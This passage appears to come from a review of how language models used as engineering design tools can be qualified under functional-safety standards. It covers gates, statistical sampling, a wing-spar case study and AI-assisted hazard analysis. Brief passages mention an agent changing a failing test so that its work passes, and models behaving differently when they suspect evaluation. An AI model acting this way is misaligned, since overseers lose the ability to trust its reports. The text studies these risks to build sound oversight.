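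It is hard to see how a language model could meet this standard. Its developer could perhaps meet it for the program that runs the model. But the model's ability to write code comes from billions of numerical parameters set in training, and nobody can trace each of them to a requirement. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, makes nearly the same distinction between a model's implementation, which engineers can often treat like other software, and a neural network's parameters, which may be too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify.

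For critical aircraft software, qualifying the tools that check the AI's work is probably more practical than qualifying the AI itself. Validas similarly advises companies that train their own AI that the training tool can often stay at TCL1 if strong independent checks follow, but that the tools that measure whether the trained AI is good enough should be TCL3. However, qualified checkers are not always available. Formal methods tools, which prove mathematically that software has certain properties, had rarely been qualified when NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* investigated whether qualifying them was feasible.

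The requirement can also extend to tools used to build or verify another tool. FAS says that for TQL-1 to TQL-4, companies must qualify these tools too if nobody checks their output. By this reasoning, a vendor that has a language model write part of a code generator must verify that part or qualify the model.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control systems, sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code of the safety system. T2 tools help test or verify the system, so they could miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can contribute to that code. A language model that writes control code would be T3, and one that only reviews it would be T2.

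On a literal reading of the standard, a model that drafts the list of hazards might be T1, much like a text editor, because that class includes tools that support requirements or design but generate no code. This seems wrong, since a missing hazard can do more damage than a coding error and no later test will check for it. ISO 26262 handles the case better because its definition covers any tool that supports an activity required by that standard, including hazard analysis.

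Vendors have started to sell AI inside qualified products. *AI Tool for Safety Engineering*, a trade-press report, describes an AI-supported development environment from Neuron Automation that is "certified as T3-qualified". A buyer would want to know whether the assessment covered the AI's suggestions. Bagnara calls talk of "certified tools" in general a marketing hoax, because a company can only qualify a tool for a specific use, and the company that uses it bears the final responsibility. Bagnara's firm sells a code checker, so this is partly a complaint about competitors, but itemis also places responsibility on the user.

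### Fixed versions, stated functions and repeatable output

Engineers developed tool qualification for compilers and similar programs. It assumes that the tool does not change, has a written specification, and gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. All three assumptions are harder to meet with a language model, some more than others.

Bagnara says that validation must take place in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration used in production. This is demanding even for a compiler. The 1999 C standard leaves 112 behaviours to implementers, so there are more than 2^112 possible versions of the language, and changing one option can make a checker analyse the wrong code. With a language model, the configuration includes the model, any instructions the vendor adds to the user's request, the documents it retrieves and the programs it can run. The vendor may change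 any of these without telling the customer. TR 5469 warns that if a model keeps learning, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. For AI used in development, its scheme allows only offline learning.

The usual reply is to pin the version. A company can pay for access to a frozen model, or run a downloadable one on its own servers, and keep the instructions and reference documents under the same version control as its source code. This solves most of the problem, but the company's model becomes outdated. A manufacturer can use the same compiler for ten years and lose some speed, but a language model from even two years ago makes many mistakes that a current one would avoid. The company will therefore want to upgrade, and each upgrade requires further validation.

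The lack of a stated function is a harder problem. For a compiler, the language standard defines what the output should do, and Bagnara expects a good validation kit to contain tens of thousands of tests based on it. "Write code that meets this requirement" has no comparable standard. The code has to be judged against a requirement in ordinary language, which two competent engineers may read differently. TR 5469 puts the lack of a prior specification first among the problems of verifying AI.

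Supporters of qualification answer that companies should narrow what the model is used for. A carmaker could allow the model only to turn a table of pedal positions and brake pressures into code with a fixed layout. The carmaker could specify this task exactly and test it widely, but an ordinary program could do it too and would be much easier to qualify. Narrowing is more useful for tasks that are easy to state but hard to program, such as finding every requirement that gives a number without a unit. Engineers can list the right answers for a few hundred old documents and see how many the model finds.

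According to FAS, the qualification plan for an aviation tool may need to address how to ensure that the tool is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Engineers can switch off this randomness, but small numerical differences between servers may still change a word.

Determinism would not make the model much easier to test, though. A compiler that translates one loop correctly will translate similar loops by the same rule, so a test gives some evidence about untested programs. A language model may handle a requirement correctly but get it wrong when someone rewords it. Even a model that always gave the same output for the same input would be untested on nearly all the inputs it receives in practice.

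Statistical testing avoids the need for a rule. The company assumes the model makes errors at some rate and estimates that rate from a sample, as in the calculation for the braking software. The sample has to resemble the real work, which gets harder as engineers discover what the model does well and give it more of that. Errors may also come in groups. If the model always misreads a certain phrase and the specification uses that phrase in 40 places, the company has 40 faults, while an estimate based on independent errors might have been one or two. The engineers could reduce this problem by sampling whole specifications rather than single functions, but the sample would then be much smaller.

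In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) compare safeguards for language models with those for older engineering tools. They sort uses of language models by impact, by how observable the output is and by how autonomously the model works. The first two criteria resemble the two questions in ISO 26262. Autonomy is a useful addition because software agents can choose their next step, which compilers cannot do. An agent may edit twenty files, run the tests and change a test that fails, and a reviewer who sees only the final code will not know that the agent changed the test after it failed. Thomas and Wagner conclude that language models offer substantial benefits but add significant development risk without proper safeguards. They also worry that engineers may reject the tools without good reason.

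### What standards for AI ask of development tools

TR 5469 combines its usage levels, which depend on where engineers use the AI, with three technology classes. For Class I, existing safety standards are enough. For Class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. According to TR 5469, deep learning models, which include language models, are likely to be Class II or III.

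The braking code would be level B1, because the AI works only during development but the function it helps to write makes automatic decisions. It would also be B1 under Validas's definition, which covers AI whose work, such as code or tests, enters the product. Software for a dashboard display that only informs the driver would be B1 for Validas, because the AI's code enters the product, but probably B2 under the report's own wording, because the function makes no decision.

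The technology class matters more than the difference between B1 and B2. For Class II, TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which engineers have to assemble from existing standards and the document's survey of methods. For Class III, it offers nothing at either level. Whether a company can qualify a language model may therefore depend on whether an assessor puts it in Class II or Class III, so a company that needs to qualify one has an incentive to argue for Class II.

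The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing it. Progress has been slow. The committee dropped the original TS 22440 document in May 2024, according to its project record, and the work continues as a series. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to that part's project record.

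ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, points to an annex in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. This is encouraging for supporters of the view because it suggests that the committee thinks companies can classify and qualify these tools. But the document was still a draft in June 2026, and companies could not yet claim to comply with it. The slides also list an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, as due for publication at the end of 2026.

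ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in cars, but its guidance corresponds to TR 5469's levels A1, A2 and C, so it does not cover AI as a development tool. One chapter concerns confidence in the software tools used to build AI models. A company can use it to assess the software that trains a pedestrian detector, but not a language model that writes braking code. For that, the company has to go back to ISO 26262, where the difficulties about versions, functions and repeatability are still unsolved.

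### Connecting claims about the model to claims about the design

A qualification report for a language model might record no errors on 6,000 functions. It would not identify which hazards this evidence helps to control, or what happens to the safety case if the next version does worse. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for connecting such evidence to hazards and to the safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The team is based at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York, as are the engineers who distinguished upstream from downstream safety.

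The structure has four connected arguments. An ethics argument weighs safety against other principles, such as fairness and human autonomy. A system argument covers the hazards of the whole system and the controls on them, such as redundancy and human oversight. The other two arguments concern the AI model. One is for models trained for a single purpose, and the other is for general-purpose models, where the evidence comes mainly from capability tests, independent audits and attempts by experts to make the model misbehave.

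Claims in one argument can refine those in another. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis. It could dangerously recommend a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's blood pressure is already high. This danger appears in the system argument, and the developers then penalise the model during training when it makes that recommendation. The claim about training matters because it traces to a specific harm to a patient.

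Most of the examples concern AI in operation. But Habli and colleagues allow the wider system to be a procedure, such as drug discovery, so a company could reasonably treat its design office as the system. For the braking code, the company might claim in the system argument that reviewers will catch any error that could release the brakes. That claim depends on an assumption about the model's errors, for instance that its output seldom confuses two units of pressure without any indication. The model argument would then need test results on that error. If an update makes the error more common, the company can see immediately which claim about its reviewers is no longer supported.

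This improves on a qualification level alone, because a TCL3 tool can pass its validation and still be wrong about something the reviewers take for granted. It also improves on a safety case that treats the AI as another draftsman, because it states what the reviewers expect from the AI. But the BIG argument does not settle how much evidence is enough, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

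General-purpose models make the connections harder to establish. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) warns that the way developers build these models can be too complex for assurance methods that assume a specific context. The carmaker knows which unit errors would be dangerous but not what was in the training data, and may need supplier agreements to find out.

### What tests of language models can and cannot tell an engineer

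Language models differ in how often they guess instead of answering "I don't know", which matters to a reviewer. A tester can measure this by asking a set of factual questions and, among those the model does not answer correctly, counting how often it gives a wrong answer rather than "I don't know".

A design assistant might fill in material properties from memory and not know 100 of them. If it guessed at 5% of those, it would invent five values and leave 95 blank, while at 60% it would invent 60. Reviewers notice a blank immediately, but an invented value for the strength of a steel looks like all the others. Engineers who checked every value against its source would not need to care which model they had, but if they checked only a sample, the choice of model would matter a lot, and they could not learn this from their domain's own methods.

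The rate is easy to misuse because it does not measure how much the model knows. A model that lacks 2% of the values and guesses 60% of those would make 12 wrong entries in 1,000. One that lacks 40% and guesses 5% of those would make 20. The second model has a much lower guessing rate but makes more errors, and it also leaves far more gaps for someone to fill. A rate measured on general facts may also not hold for engineering data, so a company would have to run the test on its own data sheets before using the result in a safety case.

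Testing also relies on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. A compiler can't distinguish a validation suite from a real project, but some language models produce text during a test saying they suspect they are being tested.

Such suspicion does not prove that a model behaves better because of the test, and it probably matters little for arithmetic such as sizing a relief valve. It matters more for claims about conduct, such as that an agent always runs the tests it reports running, because an agent could plausibly take more care when it suspects it is being evaluated. A validation report that relies on such claims needs some evidence from real work.

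A company can get that evidence by fully verifying a random sample of the AI's real output, chosen after the work is finished so that nothing marks it as a test. This resembles ISO 26262's method of building confidence from earlier use, except that someone looks for errors instead of waiting for complaints. The method is slow. A company that produces 10,000 functions a year and verifies one in twenty would check 500. If it found no errors, it could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 0.6%. The light review in the braking example required a rate below 0.05%, and showing that would take twelve years of error-free results from the same version of the model.

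## The view that safety duties should be assigned task by task

To design a wing part, a structural engineer defines its shape, models it on a computer, calculates the stresses and decides whether they are acceptable. An AI might be good at writing the computer model but add nothing to the stress calculation, which existing software does well. It might also have no authority to accept the result. Puxue Tan of Queen's University Belfast therefore argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, published in October 2026, that engineers should decide for each task whether AI takes part and what must happen before anyone uses its output, rather than give a single verdict on the AI or the project.

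Under this view, those who trust the domain's checks and those who want to qualify the AI are both partly right. If a program can check the AI's work completely, nobody needs to know the AI's error rate, but if engineers can check only a sample, that rate becomes the main evidence, and it holds for only one version of the model. Tan says the closest earlier idea is the strong guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and adds a record for each unit of work.

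A unit is a piece of work uniform enough for one rule to fit all of it. An engineering report would normally be at least two units, because a program can compare its numbers with the source files but cannot judge its conclusions. The record states the requirement, any checkable version of it, the rule, what happens if the AI's work fails, and the conditions the rule depends on. Engineers can support those conditions with a mathematical proof, data, tests and reviews, or a recorded decision by someone in authority. Until they do, the unit is not ready, and people keep doing the work as before.

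### Six rules for a unit of work

| Rule | How the work gets released | What this guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | A program accepts or rejects the AI's work | Accepted work meets the checkable version of the requirement, if the program is sound | Whether that version captures what the requirement means |
| Statistical gate | The AI's work must score above a threshold that engineers set from a checked sample | The error rate among accepted work is probably below a stated limit | Whether any particular piece of work is right |
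| Human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person does the work and labels the AI's material as advice | A named person made the decision | Whether the decision is right |
| Human acceptance of an AI draft | An authorised person accepts, revises or rejects the draft | No draft goes out without a recorded acceptance | Whether the draft is right |
| Retained conventional tool | An established program does the work within its known limits | No AI output replaces the program's output | Whether the engineers gave the program the right problem |
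| No AI | Usually, people do the work | No AI output contributed to it | How good the people's work is |

A gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether an AI-produced artefact may enter the engineering work. Suppose an AI writes a CAD program (code that builds a three-dimensional model) for a mounting plate. A deterministic gate runs the code and measures the plate's length, thickness and holes. If the gate measures correctly, every plate that gets through has the right dimensions, however unreliable the AI is.

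A deterministic gate, like any guard, is most useful where checking a task is easier than doing it. When the task is to compare a calculated stress with a limit, the check would repeat the whole task, so an AI adds nothing, and Tan would have engineers keep the program they already use. Keeping that program does not ensure a safe design, because it can solve its equations correctly after engineers have given it the wrong model, as happened at Sleipner A. Choosing the mesh, supports and simplifications is therefore a separate task that needs an engineer's judgement.

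The two rules that rely on people provide only procedural guarantees. They establish who decided and what the AI contributed, but not how likely the person was to be right, and Tan accepts that AI advice can make decisions worse.

To choose a rule, engineers first consider whether an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile. If so, they keep the tool. Otherwise they consider whether AI can usefully contribute, and whether its output may become the finished work or only serve as advice. Where it may become the finished work, they use a deterministic gate if one has already been built and tested. If not, they use a statistical gate if one has already been calibrated, and human acceptance if there is neither.

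This order is sensible, but it relies on human acceptance for tasks that nobody could build a check for, such as deciding whether a list of hazards is complete. Reviewers often have the least to compare the draft with in these tasks, so the scheme's guarantee is weakest where an omission could do the most damage.

### The cost of a statistical gate

A statistical gate suits work that engineers can check properly but not every time. Tan's hypothetical example is an AI that summarises standard inspection records for many similar parts. Engineers check a sample of summaries in full and give each a score from signals a computer can calculate, such as whether all the fields are present. They then choose a score above which errors are rare enough, and people review every summary that scores below it.

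The sample has to be large. If a fraction *e* of the accepted summaries are wrong, the chance that *k* independent ones are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*k*. When *e* is 1%, this chance falls below 5% at *k* = 299. A company that checks 299 accepted summaries and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, it must check 2,995. If its test plan allows for one error, it must check 473 for the 1% limit.

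These figures count only the summaries that pass the gate. If the gate passes 60% of summaries, the company must collect about 500 to get 299, and about 5,000 to get 2,995. Checking 2,995 accepted summaries at half an hour each would take an engineer about 1,500 hours, most of a working year. The company has to repeat much of this when the model or the kind of work changes significantly.

The calculation also assumes that the company fixed the threshold beforehand. If it uses the same sample to choose the threshold, it needs a method that accounts for this. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes one that starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping when the upper limit on the error rate exceeds the target. The standard version calculates this limit by adding √(ln(2/δ)/2*n*) to the observed error rate, where *n* is the number of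 accepted samples and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. With no observed errors, a 1% target and δ = 0.05, it needs about 18,400 accepted samples. Tighter methods need far fewer, so the choice of statistical method can matter as much as the choice of AI.

For code, tests can replace some of the expert labour. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) uses tasks with trusted test cases to calibrate a gate for deciding which programming tasks a model should attempt. The company can rerun the same tests on the next version of the model, whereas an engineer would have to review that version's summaries afresh. Someone still has to write the tests and make sure they cover what the code is meant to do.

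Engineers cannot use a statistical gate for one-off designs, because its guarantee describes a population of similar jobs and a company designs a particular wing spar only once. The company could define the population more broadly, as every bracket and spar it has designed, but the error rate would then be an average over mostly ordinary parts. An unusual spar could be much riskier without noticeably changing that average. Tan also rules out replacing the missing data with a subjective estimate of the probability. These limits exclude much of the work on reactors and offshore platforms, where companies build few copies and each site is different.

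### What a gate can miss

A gate protects people only if the checkable version of a requirement captures what the requirement means and the program checks that version correctly. Engineers can sometimes prove that the program is correct, but they generally cannot prove that the checkable version is faithful to a requirement written in ordinary language. Tan insists that a manager's approval of a checkable version records a decision and does not close this specification gap.

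In mathematics, this gap can be large even when the checking is nearly perfect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements that Google DeepMind and university mathematicians wrote in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. The contributors have found and fixed 291 statements that did not mean what they should. At least 83% of these errors arose in translating already accurate and explicit statements into Lean, and engineering requirements are rarely that clear.

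In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four language models write CAD programs for 13 simple mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, and measured the results with a geometry program. When they made their checker stricter and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 went from pass to fail and none went from fail to pass. One of the parts was an 8 mm thick plate with four holes that should have gone all the way through but stopped at 5 mm. The first checker had measured the holes' diameter and position but not their depth.

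The checkable version of a requirement can also be too strict, or the requirement itself can be ambiguous. In the same study, a practising engineer reviewed 81 of the parts without seeing the checker's verdicts, and reached a different verdict on 14. Ten of those were copies of one L-shaped bracket, whose specification did not make clear whether the wall belonged inside the 40 mm base or outside it, for a total of 48 mm. The other four were parts that the checker had failed and the engineer passed.

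The same experiment suggests that gates help. When the models wrote a program once and declared it finished, 14.1% of attempts produced valid-looking parts that broke at least one requirement. This fell to 3.2% when a model had to see measurements of its final version before it could declare the work finished. Measurements without this rule seem to have helped less. 14 of 156 attempts failed this way, compared with 5 under the rule, though that difference is barely convincing on its own. The models are older and the set of 13 parts is small, so the percentages will not carry over to other work. The missing hole depth would be just as easy to overlook with a better model.

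How many faults a gate misses depends heavily on what it checks. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) had eight models from 2025 and 2026 write programs for 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those also met the stated engineering requirements. A gate that checked only for a valid solid would have passed all 1,030, including the 598 (58%) that did not meet the requirements.

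Gates can cover more than shape. *PhyCAD* (2026) trains a model to write CAD programs. Its checker tests the geometry first, then simulates the part under load, with limits on stress, bending and weight. A part that has the right dimensions but bends too far gets a separate grade. This narrows the gap, although someone still has to choose the right loads.

In software, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, points out that the AI had no chance to respond to feedback, whereas a human programmer would have. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025. But the tests came from real projects, whose maintainers presumably thought the tests were reasonable.

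The mathematicians find such gaps by regularly running automated provers on the checkable statements in the collection. When a prover succeeds, it is usually because someone wrote the statement wrongly. An engineering firm could similarly have an AI look for absurd shapes that still pass its gate. Each shape it found would reveal a missing clause before a real part depended on it.

### Comparing a gate with the old process

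Engineers make mistakes too, so an imperfect gate may still improve on the process it replaces. Tan derives a condition for when it does, but the condition applies only to a stream of similar jobs where each result either meets or fails a requirement.

For each job, the gate either admits the AI's work or sends the job to a fallback, such as an engineer who does it by hand. Tan assumes that the fallback succeeds on the rejected jobs as often as the old process would have. The rejected jobs then cancel out, and only the admitted ones affect the comparison. On those, the AI's work can fail because it broke the checkable rule and got past the gate, which is the gate error. It can also satisfy the rule and still miss the real requirement, which is the specification gap. Together these give the most that can go wrong, so:

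change in success rate ≥ P(admit) × (old process's error on admitted cases − gate error − specification gap)

This is a lower limit because some work that breaks the checkable rule may meet the real requirement anyway.

Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs and the gate admits 800 of them. The old process would have got 24 of those (3%) wrong. With a gate error of 1% and a specification gap of 1.5%, the new process gets at most 8 + 12 = 20 wrong. The gain is therefore at least four fewer failures in 1,000 jobs, or 0.4 percentage points. If the specification gap is 3% instead, up to 32 jobs go wrong and the lower limit on the gain falls to minus 0.8 points. The company can then no longer claim that the AI hasn't made things worse, although a negative limit doesn't prove that it has.

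A sound deterministic gate has no gate error, so the gain in the example would be 1.2 points with a 1.5% specification gap and zero with a 3% gap. With this kind of gate, there is a gain only if the old engineers' error rate was higher than the specification gap. Both rates are hard to measure. To tell a 1.5% gap from a 3% gap with reasonable confidence, a company would have to check about 1,000 admitted results against the real requirement, using a more careful method than the gate.

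A company could also misuse the formula by entering the old process's overall error rate, because gates tend to admit the easier jobs, on which engineers seldom fail. If engineers got only 1% of the admitted jobs wrong, the first example would change from a gain of 0.4 points to a possible loss of 1.2. The assumption about the fallback may fail over time. An engineer who has seen the AI's rejected draft may copy its mistake, and one who now does only 200 jobs in 1,000, mostly hard ones, gets less practice.

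Tan offers no such comparison for human acceptance of an AI draft. Nothing in the record limits how many bad drafts a person accepts, and a person who redoes the work has already seen the draft.

### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the scheme on a wing spar, the long beam that carries most of a wing's load. The part was a tapered aluminium segment 2.4 metres long, fixed at one end, with a load at the tip acting in either direction. It had flat flanges along the top and bottom, a vertical web between them with four holes to save weight, and three stiffeners. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units. One used a deterministic gate, six kept conventional tools, four required human acceptance of AI material, and six relied on human judgement with AI advice. None used a statistical gate, because a one-off study has no stream of similar jobs to calibrate one on. Before the run, Tan fixed the acceptance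 criteria, tools and rules in 61 files so that any later change would be visible.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in about 40 seconds, without access to the gate's code or the reference version of the part. The gate ran the program, loaded the resulting file afresh and made 23 checks on the shape, most of them to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The first attempt passed all 23. If the AI had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program and put it through the same gate. Tan had tested the gate on 15 deliberately damaged versions of the spar, and it rejected all of them, including one with a hole 1 mm out of place and another whose program printed the correct overall dimensions but had moved a hole.

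One success is very weak evidence of how often the AI would succeed, as Tan acknowledges, and the results from Singh and colleagues suggest that older models often would not. Tan also took the specification's dimensions from an AI, and a flange that was too thin in the specification would have passed the gate. To test the gate, Tan needed a correct program for the same spar, so the AI's program added little to what was already available. The gate would become worthwhile if a company reused it for a whole family of spars.

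Conventional software then calculated the stresses by finite element analysis, using meshes of 3,218, 12,152 and finally 47,046 elements. Engineers refine a mesh to see whether the answer converges, or settles. If it does, the remaining error from the size of the elements is probably small. Tan's rule required the stress to change by less than 5% between the last two meshes. The stress could pass only if it met this rule and was below the yield limit, at which the metal starts to deform permanently.

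Tan expected that the sharp corner between the spar and its rigid support could produce very high calculated stresses at the clamped end. The highest flange stress there rose from 255 to 299 and then 340 megapascals (MPa). The rule therefore excluded the 20 cm nearest the clamp, and that peak was reported separately.

But the highest remaining stress was at the other end, in a corner of the tip where the load entered the spar through a rigid connection. Nobody had planned for high stress there. It rose from 182.6 to 246.5 MPa between the last two meshes, a change of 25.9% of the final value. The final stress was only 53% of the flange's 469 MPa yield limit, but the evaluation program still did not return a pass because the stress had not converged.

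The refusal was right, because a stress that is still rising with each refinement can't be used to measure the margin. If it grew by the same factor with each further refinement, it would exceed the yield limit at the third. The rise might also be an artefact of the model, in which the stress at a perfectly rigid connection can grow indefinitely as the elements shrink. A real joint would give slightly and spread the load. Tan could not tell from the results whether the rise was real or an artefact. After recording the verdicts, Tan found that the stress in the middle of the flange had changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends, but did not use this to change the verdict.

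The stiffeners did not converge either. Their highest stress rose from 98.4 to 117.8 MPa, and leaving out the areas next to the flanges did not fix this. The web did converge, changing by 3.5%. The spar passed both tests for buckling, in which a thin part suddenly bends sideways. The calculated buckling loads were 4.8 and 12.1 times the applied loads, against a required 1.5, and had converged to within about 0.1%.

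Tan's own approved rule had a specification gap, since it covered one end of the spar but overlooked the tip. The gap came to light because the rule required measuring the whole flange except one named zone. If the rule had instead listed the places to measure, it would probably have left out the tip, and the flange would have passed. A gate is more likely to reveal an unforeseen problem if it checks everything except stated exclusions, although an exclusion can also hide a problem.

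An engineer still had to decide what to do about the stress. Tan recorded it as a limitation, left the design unchanged and postponed a better model to a later version. That is reasonable in a research study, but a manufacturer would have had to find out whether the tip was strong enough. All 17 units were ready before the run, and 12 passed. Three needed further judgement, and the other two were decisions made before the run, so pass or fail did not apply to them.

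An earlier run of the same analysis may be the better argument for keeping such records. Tan examined 22 items in the records of an April 2026 version, made before the new rules existed, and none had all the evidence its rule required. The records described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence pointed only to unrecorded human judgement. The work may still have been correct, but a reader of the old file would have thought a program had checked things that a person had only looked at, or that perhaps nobody had checked.

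### From separate tasks to a safe system

The spar study had one run and one author, Tan, who approved the specification, reviewed the gate's code, judged the shape adequate and interpreted the results. A colleague might have noticed the tip beforehand, or might have argued that the 53% was good enough. The study also didn't compare the scheme with engineers doing the same job by hand, so nobody knows whether it saves time once someone has written the rules and tests. The study shows that engineers can apply the scheme to a real analysis, but not that doing so reduces dangerous mistakes.

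The larger problem is that Tan has no theory of how the guarantees for separate units combine into a safe system. If 17 units were each right 99% of the time and failed independently, all of them would be right only 84% of the time. Even this calculation can't be used here, because errors may be correlated and several of the guarantees, such as a record that an authorised engineer accepted a draft, are not probabilities.

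Each guarantee also assumes that the unit received valid inputs. A program that correctly compares stress with a limit can still give the wrong result if the stress was calculated for the wrong load. Tan requires each record to state its assumptions about inputs, which would let someone check that the previous unit satisfies them, but leaves the method of checking to future work. Design is also iterative. If the stress is too high, an engineer thickens the flange, which changes the specification, so the gate that depends on it has to run again. The spar went through this sequence once, but a real wing might go through it dozens of times.

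A check can also be missed because no unit covers it. Suppose a gate checks the dimensions of a pressure vessel and an engineer reviews "everything else". The engineer may assume that the gate checks whether a welder can reach the joints, while whoever wrote the gate assumes that the engineer does. Tan recognises this danger and requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, but that evidence again comes mostly from human judgement. As gates narrow what reviewers look at, safety depends more on the judgement of whoever divided the work into units.

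An older objection is that automating some tasks changes the ones left to people. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticised the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that designers used to divide work between people and automation. They argued that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills, so a division based on the old tasks cannot succeed. Tan's scheme is less vulnerable to this objection because it assigns work according to the available checks rather than who is better at it. But it still assumes that the engineer's judgement stays the same when AI takes over neighbouring tasks. An engineer who draws a spar by hand spends hours thinking about how the load gets into the tip. One who receives a finished shape with 23 passed checks has less reason to think about it, even though judging the load is still officially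 the engineer's job.

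## The view that people and AI must be assessed together

Suppose an AI drafts a list of hazards for a robot that helps elderly people at home. Every entry is correct, but the list covers only mechanical failures and collisions. It leaves out how a person with dementia might react when the robot's arm moves unexpectedly. An engineer who checks the list entry by entry will find nothing wrong. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that such a list also makes the engineer less likely to think of the missing hazard. If so, a company can't learn how good its hazard analysis is by assessing the AI and the engineer separately. Siddique wants companies to qualify the workflow instead, including who sees what, in what order and with how much time.

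Under the existing tool qualification rules, a plausible but incomplete list does not count as a malfunction, so Siddique thinks the rules miss the most dangerous case. The same objection can be made to the task-by-task scheme.

Siddique argues that better tests of the AI would not solve the problem. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but engineers have no similar test for a hazard analysis. The severity of a hazard depends on where the product is used. An unexpected robot arm movement is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. Nobody can confirm that a list of hazards is complete before the product is in use, and five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. Siddique also divides competence in safety engineering into domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience,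 understanding of context, and judgement. Language models do well on standards but have gaps in the last three, which people develop by seeing how their predictions turn out. The "competence shadow" is the way an AI with this uneven competence narrows an engineer's thinking.

### How an AI's list can narrow the search

Siddique describes four mechanisms. One is framing, in which the engineer adopts the AI's categories. If the list is organised around collisions and broken parts, a hazard caused by confusion or fear has no obvious place in it. Another is attention. Checking an entry takes a predictable amount of time and shows progress, while looking for missing hazards is open-ended and may turn up nothing, so engineers spend more of their effort on checking. Siddique estimates that share at 60 to 70%.

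An engineer who thinks of something new may doubt it, because the AI has presumably processed far more analyses than any one person. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. Some vendors advertise cuts of 60 to 80% in certification effort. If a shorter schedule causes no visible drop in quality, managers have a reason to shorten it again.

Experiments on automation bias make the first three mechanisms plausible, and the fourth is a familiar complaint in engineering. Siddique's contribution is a model of how they combine. If the AI finds a share *a* of the hazards and an engineer working alone would find a share *h*, then when the engineer reviews the AI's list, the pair finds

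*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *t* × *h*

Here *t* is the fraction of the normal time that the engineer gets, and *s* is the combined effect of framing, attention and self-doubt. Siddique sets these three at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, so *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168.

If a product has 100 hazards and an AI finds 65 of them, an engineer who finds 85% when working alone should find about 30 of the other 35, for a total of 95. Framing reduces that 30 to 24, attention reduces it to 7, and self-doubt reduces it to 5. If the company also cuts the engineer's time to 0.6 of normal, the engineer finds only 3. The pair then finds 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone with the full time.

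Siddique chose these values to illustrate a moderate effect, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The value for attention matters most, since it accounts for 17 of the 27 lost hazards. It is based on the assumption that an engineer who spends 30% of the effort on searching finds 30% as many hazards, and the value for time is based on a similar assumption. Both may exaggerate the loss, because engineers probably find the obvious hazards early. On the other hand, the hazards an AI misses may be harder than average for people to find, too, and the model doesn't account for this.

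The conclusion also holds with milder values. If framing, attention, self-doubt and time were each 0.9, the pair would find about 84.5% of the hazards, slightly fewer than the engineer would find alone.

It depends more on how good the AI is. Siddique says that AI-first review stops doing harm once the AI alone can find 74% of the hazards, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%. At 74%, the pair would find only 76%. This correction makes AI-first review look worse, but any such threshold is hard to reconcile with Siddique's claim that the outcome depends entirely on how people use a tool, not on how capable it is. With an AI that found 90% of the hazards, the pair would find about 91%, even with all four mechanisms at Siddique's values. Models have improved quickly, so some may reach the threshold soon. Showing that a particular model has reached it would be difficult because, as Siddique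 says, nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare it with.

### Four ways to arrange the work

Siddique compares AI-first review with three other arrangements. The last column of the table shows each result recalculated from the paper's formulas with one assumption changed.

| Arrangement | How it works | Hazards found, according to Siddique | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% | 73% with three reviewers |
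| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results | 88% | 84% with one person |
| AI for support tasks | People do the analysis, while the AI formats it, fills in templates and cross-references standards | 84% | 79% if the boundary between the tasks fails 15% of the time instead of 3% |
| Engineer first | An engineer completes an analysis, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% | 67% if the engineer's time is cut to 0.6 |

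Independent analysis prevents framing, misplaced attention and self-doubt because nobody sees the AI's list until they have finished their own. But its 88% figure comes from three people and an AI, while the 68% figure for AI-first review comes from one person and an AI. With three reviewers in each case, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 15.

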